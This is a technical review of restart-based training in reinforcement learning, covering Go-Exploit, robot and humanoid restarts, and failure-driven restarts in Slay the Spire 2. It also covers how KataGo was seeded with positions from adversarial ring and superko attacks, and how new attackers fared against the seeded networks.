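Suppose move A wins 60% of the time and move B 50%, but the network estimates only a 40% chance of winning from the positions after A. The program plays B, so its games improve its estimates for the positions after B but not after A, and the error can last for a long time. The opposite error tends to correct itself. If the network overrates A, the program plays A, loses more often than estimated and lowers the estimate. Starting some games from the positions after A supplies the results that ordinary self-play leaves out. In terms of coverage theory, training hardly visits these positions even though best play goes through them.

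Including search positions had mixed results. In Connect Four, agents trained from a circular archive of search positions beat those trained from a circular archive of played positions in 60% of games at step 300 and 53% at step 600. In 9x9 Go, the agents trained from played positions won 60% of games at step 300 and 53% at step 900. Trudeau and Bowling found that using search positions produced more distinct positions at every stage of a Connect Four game, but only in the early part of a Go game, which may partly explain the difference.

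How long played positions stay in the archive made hardly any difference. The circular and expanding versions split their games almost evenly.

### Why Go-Exploit learns faster

Trudeau and Bowling propose three causes: Go-Exploit explores late positions more, it finishes more games per training step, and it can learn with less random play. They changed everything at once, so their measurements only partly separate the three causes.

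Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero overall, especially late in the game, while AlphaZero visited more near the beginning. In Connect Four, AlphaZero's count dropped off after move 10, when it stops picking moves at random. In 9x9 Go, its count stayed fairly level throughout the game. AlphaZero's shortage of late positions was therefore smaller in Go than in Connect Four, yet Go-Exploit's advantage was larger in Go, so deeper exploration probably doesn't fully explain that advantage.

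The number of finished games matters because AlphaZero trains its estimates for all positions in a game towards the same result, so a 9x9 Go game of 55 positions provides only one independent result. Games that start from archived positions are shorter, so 4,096 positions gave Go-Exploit more than 147 results, compared with 75 for AlphaZero. In Connect Four, the figures were more than 323 and 147. Doubling the number of results cuts the random error of an average by about 30%. The ratio was similar in both games, so the extra results alone don't explain why Go-Exploit helped more in Go, unless each extra result is worth more there.

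Both causes should make the network's estimates more accurate, and Go-Exploit's estimates were more accurate than AlphaZero's. In 9x9 games from the ordinary start, the mean squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the Go-Exploit versions. AlphaZero did worse even though all of its training games began from that position, compared with only about a tenth of Go-Exploit's. However, each program was tested on its own games, and some programs' games may be easier to predict.

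Two further experiments suggest that the value of extra game results depends on the game. KataGo searches some moves thoroughly and others only briefly, so that games finish sooner. Adding this technique made Go-Exploit learn even faster in Connect Four, so game results were apparently still scarce there. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tried a similar scheme in chess and abandoned it. The brief searches took 43% of the search effort, but their positions were not used as main training examples, and there was no sign that the extra finished games made up for this.

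Less random play is the weakest of the three explanations. In 9x9 Go, three of the versions did best with one random move per game, while AlphaZero did best with two. But the version with a random sample of search positions ended up with the same settings as AlphaZero and still won 67% of its games at step 900. In Connect Four, the version with a circular archive of search positions also ended up with AlphaZero's settings, and it won 63% at step 600.

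Go-Exploit's play was no less random overall than AlphaZero's. Its 9x9 games were about half as long, and each began with its own random moves. At equal settings, about 7% of Go-Exploit's moves fell in the random phase, compared with about 4% of AlphaZero's. When Go-Exploit made one random move per game, the two shares were about the same.

The remaining explanations for Go-Exploit's lead are exploration and the extra game results, which always occurred together. Comparing the programs after equal numbers of finished games, instead of equal numbers of positions, would help separate their effects. If Go-Exploit still led, exploring more varied positions would have some value beyond the extra results.

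### KataGo's openings and branches

KataGo already varies its training games, though less drastically. It samples the first few moves from the network's move probabilities, without a search. It also sometimes returns to a position and tries a different move. From some early positions, it compares several random moves and plays the best one.

Trudeau and Bowling added these KataGo features to AlphaZero, but only in Connect Four. AlphaZero with these features learned slightly faster than plain AlphaZero and clearly slower than Go-Exploit. Adding KataGo's branches to Go-Exploit brought no further gain. The effect was probably small because most of these variations stay close to the opening. In KataGo's own training, most mid-game branches also stop after a move or two, so they provide almost no new game results.

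### Restarts in robot control

Go-Exploit extends an earlier method for single agents. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots that could restart from states they had already visited, and tested them only from ordinary starts. Restarted episodes supplied 10% of the agent's steps. On two walking and running tasks, a restarted episode lasted at most 10 steps, while an ordinary one could last 1,000. If the ordinary episodes ran to full length, about 92% of all episodes on these tasks were restarts, so the share of restarts in training depends heavily on whether one counts steps or episodes.

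Restarting from states sampled uniformly from recent experience helped a little with a two-legged runner and a lot with a humanoid, which is much harder to control. Favouring states where the agent's value estimate had just turned out to be wrong worked slightly better than uniform sampling on the runner but worse on the humanoid, so it had no consistent advantage. Each result is an average of only five runs.

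The clearest result came from a robot arm that had to throw a ball into a goal and got a reward only when it succeeded. Tavakoli and colleagues restarted the agent from its most successful episodes, rather than choosing states for variety or difficulty. All 42 runs with restarts learned the task, while 80% of the runs without them learned nothing useful. The runs that did learn reached just under 50% success, with or without restarts. However, the comparison included only runs in which the ball had hit the goal by luck early on, which happened about one time in ten.

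### Forced openings in Hex

A simpler way to add variety is to make the first moves for the program. Daliri (2022), in *Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero*, did this in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. Training games began with one, two or three moves drawn at random from all legal ones, including bad ones. One agent trained on a mixture of all three lengths, and a control agent trained with no forced moves. Each agent was scored on the share of test positions, all solved beforehand by a solver, in which it chose a winning move.

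On a 6x6 board, the control agent finished at 77% as Black and 80% as White, while the agents with forced openings finished between 90% and 100%. On an 8x8 board, the control agent's best scores were 48% and 52%. Agents with openings of one move, three moves or mixed length reached best scores between 71% and 76%, and those with two-move openings reached 55% and 61%. The control agent stopped improving after about 60 of the 200 training steps, while most of the others kept improving. Forced openings therefore seem to have raised the agents' final level more than their learning speed.

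The evidence is weak, though, because Daliri trained only one agent per condition. There is no obvious reason for two forced moves to work so much worse than one or three, so the gap may reflect chance differences between runs. Daliri also compared the agents on solved positions because full games were too slow. That test is a poor measure of how well the agents with forced openings would play from an empty board, since they never chose the first move of a game in training.

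### Longer training and larger games

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Go-Exploit in longer runs, using the circular archive of played positions, in 9x9 Go, 10x10 Othello and 11x11 Hex. A run in Go used 48 million positions, 13 times as many as in the original experiment, but a smaller network. Go-Exploit again led AlphaZero early on, but the lead faded. At the end it was 20 Elo points ahead in Othello, 20 behind in Go and 38 behind in Hex. With two runs per game and 200 games per evaluation, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

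Against other programs, Go-Exploit did slightly better than AlphaZero in all three games. It won 49.5% of its games against several versions of KataGo and 89.2% against the Hex program MoHex, while AlphaZero won 45.5% and 83.6%. In Othello the gap was about one percentage point. Varied starting positions may prepare a program for opponents that play differently from it, even when they don't help against similar programs. Two runs are too few to be confident of this.

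Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong 9x9 network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of similar size. Neither ordinary self-play nor Go-Exploit made a meaningful difference, with win rates of 70.2% and 69.2% respectively. They suggest that the program can learn from almost any position early in training, but later it has mastered most of them and usually learns little from a random one. The program's average error on randomly chosen positions did fall during training, especially in Hex, which supports this explanation. Choosing starting positions by the size of past errors raised the win rate to 78.2%, so the network still had room to improve.

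Braun's chess program is a larger system, trained on 3.25 million games. About half of these began from archived positions, which were not chosen for variety alone, since the archive favoured positions with untried alternatives and large corrections to the value estimate. Most of the other games began with up to eight random moves, and only about one game in 18 began from the normal starting position. The program still became very strong, scoring 53% against the chess engine Stockfish 13 with limited search. A program can evidently learn to play ordinary games well even when a large share of its training games have unusual starts, but Braun did not measure how much the restarts contributed.

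None of these experiments used Go on the full 19x19 board, where the gain could be larger or smaller. Full-size games are several times longer, so always starting from the beginning leaves more late positions unexplored and yields fewer results per position. Trudeau and Bowling suggest that the gain may therefore be greater in larger games. But the strongest Go programs train for far longer than any of these runs, and the gain from uniformly chosen starts shrank as training went on.

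These studies measured only ordinary performance, so they do not show whether varied starting positions protect against attacks such as the ring trap. One reason to doubt it is that KataGo's varied openings and branches did not prevent the weakness. Another is that an archive of the program's own games would contain few rings, so drawing positions from it uniformly would rarely select one. If rings arise in 0.1% of games and stay on the board for a fifth of each of those games, only about 0.02% of the archived positions contain one.

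## Restarting from the places where the agent loses

When starting states are drawn uniformly from an agent's own games, the agent already handles most of them well. A training program can instead keep track of where the agent loses and restart it there more often. Chen and Xie tried this in the video game Slay the Spire 2 and compared it with uniform restarts.

### Earlier methods that start near success

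Restart methods grew out of tasks in which an untrained agent never succeeds and so has nothing to learn from. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a ring onto a peg and to turn a key in a lock, rewarding it only for success. They put the arm at the goal, let it make 50 random movements and used the states it passed through as starting states. After each round of training, they kept the starting states from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time and made further random movements from those. The starting states therefore spread outwards from the goal as the arm improved.

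Robot arms trained only from ordinary starts reached the goal about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and they succeeded only from positions very close to the goal. With the reverse curriculum, they succeeded from much further away. Dropping the 10–90% filter slowed learning, but the method still beat ordinary training. The method works only if random movements can lead from the goal back to the ordinary starts. This condition would fail if, for example, the robot could break something.

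In *Backplay*, Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) used a recorded demonstration instead of random movements. The agent first starts near the end of the demonstration, and its starting point is gradually moved back to the ordinary start. They tested this in Pommerman, a game in which four players try to blow each other up. When the reward depended only on the final result, agents trained this way beat the program that had supplied the demonstrations. Agents that always started from the beginning, or from uniformly chosen points in the demonstration, learned almost nothing.

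In simpler mazes, choosing starting points uniformly worked nearly as well. Resnick and colleagues expect little benefit if a task can begin in many different places, because one demonstration covers few of them. A poor demonstration can even slow the agent down by keeping it away from a better route.

Go-Explore, which Chen and Xie also list as a forerunner, keeps an archive of promising states and returns to one of them before exploring further. All of these methods choose states that are close to success or look promising, whereas a state that an agent passed through before losing may be no easier than the start of the game.

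### How the Slay the Spire agent returns to its losses

The study uses single-player runs of Slay the Spire 2, where no opponent can learn to exploit the agent, so it measures only ordinary performance. A run has three acts. In each act the player fights monsters, stronger enemies called elites and a boss, and collects cards for later fights. Winning a run at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement with Ironclad, one of five playable characters, the third act's boss fight accounted for 7% of the agent's decisions but 59% of its losses.

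To restart in the middle of a run, the program has to recreate the state exactly. Chen and Xie run the game's own code, which always produces the same run from the same random seed and actions, so they store only the seed and the list of actions and replay them when they need the state. The program then compares the resulting observation with a stored fingerprint. In one calibration run, all 3,765 completed restarts matched. Every starting state is reachable because the agent has already reached it. Replaying the moves takes simulation time, but the agent doesn't train on them.

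The program sorts these states into twelve situations, four per act: the start of the act and the opening move of each kind of fight (monster, elite and boss). Each parallel copy of the game keeps its 16 most recent states per situation, so the 256 copies in the controlled study below keep up to about 49,000 states in total.

A failure map decides how often to practise each situation. Every ten training iterations, the program collects the defeats from runs that began at ordinary starts. A defeat in a fight adds 0.65 to that kind of fight and 0.35 to the start of its act, which stands for the choices of cards made since then. A defeat outside a fight counts towards the start of the act. If D_t(s) is the new total for situation s, the map is

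L_t(s) = 0.5 L_{t−1}(s) + D_t(s).

An old defeat thus loses half its weight at every update of the map, and after five updates it counts for 1/32. The program turns the map into probabilities with

p_t(s) = (L_t(s) / ΣL_t + 0.02) / 1.24,

where ΣL_t is the sum over all twelve situations. The added 0.02 guarantees every situation at least 1.6% of the restarts. If every defeat happened at the third act's boss, that fight would get 54% of the restarts, the start of the third act 30% and each of the other ten situations 1.6%.

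Each new episode is a restart with probability 0.5, so the injection share β is 0.5. Restarted episodes supplied roughly a third of the decisions in the controlled study, an estimate based on the average length of runs in the condition without restarts.

Once the program has picked a situation, it chooses among the stored states with weights

w = 0.1 + 4q(1 − q), where q = (ℓ + 1) / (n + 2).

Here n is the number of restarts from that state so far and ℓ is how many of them the agent lost. A state that the program has never used has q = 0.5 and the maximum weight of 1.1. After eight restarts, the weight falls to 0.46 if the agent has lost all of them or won all of them. The formula favours states with an uncertain outcome, much like Florensa and colleagues' filter, and some methods use the same product q(1 − q) to score whole tasks by how much an agent can learn from them. The program uses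 the failure map to concentrate practice on situations with many defeats, and uses the weights to choose less often the states within each situation from which the agent always loses.

### Eighteen training runs

Chen and Xie tested the failure map with two characters, Regent and Silent, at the lowest difficulty. For each character, they trained networks from three random initializations, each under three conditions: ordinary starts only, restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations, and restarts that followed the failure map. The two restart conditions used the same injection share and the same weights within each situation, so they differed only in how they divided practice among situations.

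Each of the 18 runs trained an agent on 50 million decisions. The agents then all played the same 1,024 new games from ordinary starts. The table shows how many they won.

| | Ordinary starts | Uniform restarts | Failure-driven restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent, network 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent, network 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent, network 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
| **Regent, average** | 6.97% | 6.97% | 10.55% |
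| Silent, network 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent, network 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent, network 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |
| **Silent, average** | 5.57% | 5.21% | 5.60% |

For Regent, failure-driven restarts beat both uniform restarts and ordinary starts with every network. Uniform restarts had the same average as ordinary starts, so the gain came from the choice of situations rather than from more varied starting states. In board games, by contrast, Go-Exploit's more varied starts did bring early gains.

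For Silent, the three methods have nearly equal averages, and the best method differs from one network to another. Agents trained from ordinary starts won 28, 29 and 114 games. This spread of 8.4 percentage points within one method is more than twice the largest difference between any two methods' averages.

Three networks per character are too few for firm conclusions. If the failure map made no difference, it would still beat uniform restarts with all three Regent networks one time in eight. The size of the Regent differences makes chance a less likely explanation. A standard 95% interval for the gain over uniform restarts runs from about 1 to 6 percentage points for Regent and from about −3 to +4 for Silent. (This assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which can't be checked with three values.) The Silent results are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a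 gain as large as Regent's.

A smaller pilot gave less consistent results. It trained one existing Regent agent for about two million more decisions, three times with each method, and tested the resulting agents on 200 games. Failure-driven restarts did better than uniform ones by 6 and 4 points in two comparisons and worse by 3.5 points in the third.

The methods trained on the same number of decisions but used different amounts of simulation. To reach their starting states, the failure-driven runs replayed 45% as many decisions as they trained on, and the uniform runs replayed 50%. Extra simulation therefore can't explain the advantage of failure-driven restarts over uniform ones, but the failure-driven runs did use more simulation than the runs from ordinary starts.

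Compared with uniform restarts, the failure map moved practice towards the starts of acts and the bosses of the first two acts, and away from monster and elite fights in the third, which isn't quite what its motivation suggests. The third act's boss got 8.5% of Regent's restarts, compared with 7.2% under uniform allocation, and its share for Silent went down slightly. These agents trained only briefly and still lost about nine runs in ten, presumably often before the third act. Regent's gain may therefore have come from practising early situations that were blocking the agent at the time, and it isn't evidence that practising a rare, late bottleneck helps.

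### Why counting losses can mislead

Chen and Xie use an example to show that the situation with the most losses isn't always the best one to practise. Suppose a run has two stages, and the agent gets through the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, independently. It then wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of its runs.

Out of 100 runs, the agent loses 40 in the first stage and 30 of the remaining 60 in the second. Allocating practice in proportion to losses therefore puts 57% of it in the first stage and 43% in the second. But if practice can raise either stage's success rate by 0.1, improving the first stage gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% wins, while improving the second gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the second stage is the better choice even though the agent loses fewer runs there.

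Loss counts point to the wrong stage here because more runs reach the first stage than the second. With any number of independent stages, the overall win rate J0 is the product of the stages' success rates. Raising one stage's success rate p by a small amount δ adds J0 × δ / p, so the gain is largest where p is lowest. Dividing the losses in each stage by the number of runs that reach it would give failure rates of 40% and 50%, which correctly identify the second stage as the one to improve.

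Failure rates are still not enough to decide where the agent should practice if practice improves some stages more than others. The agent may have little left to learn at a stage where it often fails, or it may be unable to win there because of something that happened earlier. A rule for allocating practice should therefore also depend on how quickly practice raises the success rate.

### Practising only the second boss

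At the highest difficulty, a run of Slay the Spire 2 ends with two boss fights in a row. When Chen and Xie replayed an Ironclad agent on 400 seeds, 63% of its runs reached the first boss, 64% of those beat it, and 32% of the runs that beat the first boss also beat the second. By the formula above, raising the success rate at the second boss by five points would add about two points to the overall win rate, while the same improvement in either reaching or beating the first boss would add about one. The second boss therefore looked like the best place to practise.

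They restarted training episodes at the second boss with varying amounts of health, added a reward for the outcome of each fight, and repeated every practised fight four times. For comparison, they continued training the same agents for equally long with their usual method, which already included failure-driven restarts. Out of 1,024 test games, Ironclad won 141 with the extra boss practice and 138 without it, not a meaningful difference. Regent won 102 with the practice and 138 without, a drop of 3.5 percentage points.

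The difference between the two Regent agents is unlikely to be luck in the test games. The agent without boss practice won 101 games that the other agent lost, and the reverse happened in 65 games (p = 0.013 after correcting for two comparisons). However, the experiment compares only one trained agent per character and method, so it provides even less evidence about the method than the three networks in the controlled study. The new reward and the repeated fights could also have caused the drop.

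Ironclad may not have improved partly because many runs were already lost before the boss fights. Chen and Xie took 125 runs that ended at the final bosses and replayed each one 12 times from the start of the third act. In 72% of cases, none of the replays won. In 58%, replaying only the boss fights didn't produce a win either. They conclude that the deck from the first two acts was too weak in those cases, which practice at the second boss can't fix. The failure map doesn't account for this problem either, because it assigns a defeat in the third act only to situations in that act.

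Some of the fights were winnable, though. When a tree-search program took over in identical situations at the second boss, it won 19 fights to the Ironclad agent's 7, and 20 to the Regent agent's 5. Letting the search play both final bosses would have raised the overall win rates by about three points. Yet when Chen and Xie trained their network to imitate the search's choices, it played these fights worse than before. The success rate at the second boss was low, as the formula requires, but the network seems to have been unable to learn much there, at least with these methods.

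Regent's drop is harder to explain. It is within the limit from the mixture formula, since at an injection share of 0.5, performance from ordinary starts can fall by as many points as performance from the hard starts rises.

Failure-driven restarts were also part of the longer training that produced the study's best agents. At the highest difficulty, for example, the win rate with the character Defect rose from 3.0% to 8.1%. But the study did not repeat this training without restarts, so they may account for most of this gain, some of it, or none.

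### Failure rates in robot motion

Researchers who train humanoid robots to copy recorded human movements use similar restarts. A recording can last several minutes, and a training episode can begin at any moment in it. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) divides each recording into one-second segments and starts more often in those with a high failure rate. Dividing failures by attempts avoids the error in the two-stage example. *BeyondMimic* also starts more often in the seconds before a difficult segment, since a robot usually falls because of something it did shortly before. It draws a fixed share of starts uniformly so that the robot doesn't forget the easy parts.

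With these restarts, the robot learned two short movements in 1,500 and 1,800 training iterations, compared with 3,000 and 2,800 without them. The effect was much larger on three long recordings, which the robot learned to complete in 8,000 to 10,000 iterations. Without the restarts, it still failed after 30,000 iterations, at moments such as a cartwheel or a spinning jump. When starts are chosen uniformly from a long recording, only a tiny share of them fall in any single difficult second.

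The benefit is sometimes smaller. *Stubborn* (2026) combined a similar sampling rule with an adaptive rule for ending episodes, and together they reduced the average error in joint positions from 120.7 to 119.4, or about 1%. Because this error is averaged over whole movements, it may barely change when the robot improves in a few difficult seconds, even though those seconds determine whether it can complete the recording.

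Failure counts can also mislead because the agent in training differs from the finished one. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, points out that a robot in training acts with added noise and under randomly varied physics. Some movements are impossible to learn under these conditions and keep getting extra restarts, while movements that only the finished controller gets wrong receive no more than the uniform share. Chen therefore tested the current version of the finished controller under real operating conditions every 125 iterations and assigned 15% of restarts to the places where it failed.

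In one version of the training program, restarting from places where the agent loses cut the number of failed test runs from 55 to 14 across three training runs. In a later version, which failed less often even without these restarts, the number fell from 18 to 9, but the results of the individual runs overlapped too much to establish an effect.

A test with a single training run shows more directly that lack of practice caused some of the failures. In one recording, the person rolled on the floor and then stood up. A robot that trained on this recording alone soon stopped failing. When a robot trained on all 40 recordings, only about 1% of restarts began in the ten seconds before the difficult moment, and late in training it still failed in 2% to 19% of tests. After Chen made 10% of restarts begin in those ten seconds, it failed in none of 256 tests.

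A difficult passage can receive a larger share of the restarts than of the practice. In Chen's system, the controller learns from states that the simulated robots have visited recently, and episodes that begin in a difficult passage soon move past it. One passage received 15.6% of the restarts but made up only 9.0% of the states from which the controller practised. A newly discovered failure received 18.2% of the restarts but at first made up only 2.5% of the practice, and the stored states took about 400 iterations to catch up.

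The Slay the Spire agent has a similar mismatch between training and testing. During training it samples its actions from its policy, and the failure map counts the resulting defeats. In tests it uses an average of its recent weights and always plays the most probable action. The map may therefore include defeats that the tested agent would have avoided.

### Restarting Pac-Man just before a death

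Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, applied restarts to a much larger network, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B. In this part of their study, the model received the Pac-Man maze as text and chose one of four directions at each step. It had three extra lives and 512 steps to collect all the ordinary pellets. Training had seven stages of increasing difficulty, and the researchers used restarts only in the last, which has four ghosts and 118 pellets. In that stage, 80% of episodes began from a game state saved 4 to 32 steps before a death.

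The untrained model won none of 96 games from ordinary starts on eight last-stage test mazes. After 335 training updates it won 78, or 81%. But it was already winning 57 after 249 updates, just before the last stage began, so most of the improvement came before any restarts. The rest could be due to the restarts or to more training on the final task.

The study had no comparison run without restarts, so it doesn't isolate their effect, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the whole training recipe. Performance also fluctuated during training. One version of the run won 77 games after 270 updates, 27 after 305 and 61 after 310. On a larger maze with 192 pellets, the agents from updates 270 and 310 each won none of 96 games.

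The study is more informative about what can go wrong when a program chooses starting states by looking for deaths. In one late batch of training, the agent won all 192 games. Of these, 132 were restarts in the last stage, and 96 of those restarts began with at most 15 of the 118 pellets left, including 48 with only one. All 132 came from eleven saved states, which the program had taken from three games on two mazes. The agent had gone on to win all three games despite the deaths. A state just before a death is dangerous for the next few steps, but an agent with lives to spare and one pellet left will probably still win.

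Such easy starts teach the agent little. The learning algorithm plays twelve games from each start and reinforces the actions in the games that score above the group's average, so it reinforces nothing when all twelve score the same. Chen and Xie's weights would have reduced this problem, because a state's weight falls to about a third of its initial value after twelve wins out of twelve.

Concentrating on a few easy starts also made the training win rate useless as a measure of ordinary performance. In the next batch, the agent won 114 of 120 restarted games in the last stage, but only 16 of 36 games from ordinary starts.

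## Seeding self-play with positions from known attacks in Go

KataGo could not learn about rings by restarting from its own losses, because its self-play games hardly ever contained one. Its developer, David Wu, instead based starting positions on the games of an attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained to beat KataGo. KataGo has trained on such positions since December 2022, and researchers have trained new attackers against the resulting networks, with results that show how much these positions help against the old attack and against new ones.

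### How the ring attack works

The attacker first sacrifices a small group of stones. KataGo surrounds the group, which Go players would call dead because it has no room to become safe. Dead stones usually don't need to be removed right away, and KataGo plays elsewhere. But the stones around the dead group now form a ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds from the outside.

The ring and the group inside it are then in a race, because whichever runs out of liberties first is captured. KataGo can win by capturing the inner group. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur would almost always make the right decision. But KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program keeps playing elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring.

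In a typical game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started its small group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that the ring was lost, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

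This timing matters when choosing hard starting positions, because a game that begins shortly before move 189 lets KataGo practise the rescue, while one that begins later can teach it only that the ring is lost.

### How the attacker learned it

Wang and colleagues had their attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained the attacker only on its own moves because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker searched ahead like other AlphaZero-style programs, except that it sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. It could therefore predict KataGo's moves fairly well without access to the network's weights.

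The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent. So the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, they gradually raised KataGo's visits, the number of search steps per move.

The first weakness found with this method was that an attacker could trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the trick worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all.

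Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which eventually discovered rings. After 220 million training steps, it was capturing large groups with few liberties, but most of these groups were not rings. By 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but until nearly 500 million steps it still struggled against a KataGo that searched ahead.

The finished attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, where a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's later networks are already superhuman at 64 visits.

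The attacker's training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and ranked as a novice on a public Go server. An expert on the research team learned the attack from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

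### Rings in KataGo's training games

KataGo was already using hard starting positions to address other weaknesses. According to Tseng and colleagues, 14% of its self-play games begin from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, and it has done this since at least 2021. Some of these positions come from the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Wu also trained a version of KataGo on a single famous problem, as Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* discusses.

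At first, only 0.08% of self-play games began from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Online players then found other kinds of rings that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added positions with these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Even this small share was enough to stop the original attacker almost completely. Against the network from May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits, and about 6% when KataGo barely searched. Tseng and colleagues note that the attacker's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall dramatically.

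KataGo's training website lists about 50 recorded positions per game. At that rate, KataGo played roughly 25 million training games between the start of the ring seeding and May 2024. Even a share of 0.08% to 0.3% would mean that 20,000 to 75,000 games began with a ring.

The seeding also seems to have changed how the network processes rings in particular. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and the other with a broken one. The clearest differences were in a few channels of its 26th layer. When they compared networks from before and after the seeding on the same ring position, the same channels stood out, and the seeding had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

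### New attacks on the seeded networks

Robustness to the original attacker did not extend to new attackers. The table shows how often various attackers beat KataGo. The last column gives the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
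|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring seeding | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
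| May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack relies on the superko rule instead of a ring. The rule forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back. That capture would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo can't make it, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

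KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the superko rule in force. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the likely cause is again a lack of examples. Wu also found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so training on rings probably did not create the weakness.

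In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the latest ring attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the large-ring attacker, which builds a bigger, oblong ring. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, so KataGo was already vulnerable to larger rings before these additions.

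The seeding made KataGo harder to beat. No new attacker matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate required more computation than before. The ring attacker from December 2023 built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which may mean fewer shapes still worked. The team's Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack at 512 visits. He found the large ring much easier to copy, and beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

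It is less clear whether continued seeding made each new attack require more computation. Retraining the ring attacker took 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 network and 1,098 for the December 2023 network, but only 293 for the May 2024 network, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The computation required did not rise, even though the May 2024 network had trained with ring positions for 4.7 times as long as the May 2023 one, measured in training data. But the attackers followed different training schedules. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attacker progressed slowly because of its schedule and because it happened to settle on a shape that was hard to improve.

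### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no hand-written positions. For nine rounds, they alternated between training the June 2022 network, which had never trained on the ring positions, and the original ring attacker. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved defender.

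The defender learned from both sides' moves in self-play but from just its own moves in games against the attacker, so those games supplied only about 10% of its training data on moves.

The defender quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because games against them stayed in its training data. Over the nine rounds, training the defender to fix known weaknesses took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

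The defender never trained against the ninth-round attacker, which won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this attacker took 26% as much computation as training the defender.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played against the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from the original ring attacker and won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The other started from an early version of that attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, and won 81% and 4% at the same visit counts. It too ended up using rings, this time held together by connections that are normally strong. At the end it threatens to cut one of these connections, and the defender protects the connection instead of saving the whole ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu agreed that this is still a ring attack.

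The nine rounds may have covered a wider range of rings than KataGo's seeding had by December 2023. The ninth-round attacker beat the December 2023 KataGo network in 36% of games at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. The ring attacker that had trained against that KataGo network won only 5% of its games against the nine-round defender. However, the nine-round defender spent a far larger share of its training on rings, so these results don't show that playing against an attacker is better than starting from ring positions. The attacker trained against KataGo may also have been more specialised.

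### What happened to ordinary strength

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the ring positions on KataGo's ordinary strength. The seeded networks became stronger over time, but they also trained longer, and the later ones had a new architecture. Measuring the effect would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include ring positions, and neither Wu nor the two research teams report such a comparison.

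If theory is right, seeding at a share of 0.08% should lower the win rate by at most about 0.08 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would take a match of about 1.6 million games. KataGo's website lists 2.1 million rating games across all 958 of its networks. About 2,500 games would be enough to detect a change of two percentage points, so the comparison could at least rule out a large gain or loss.

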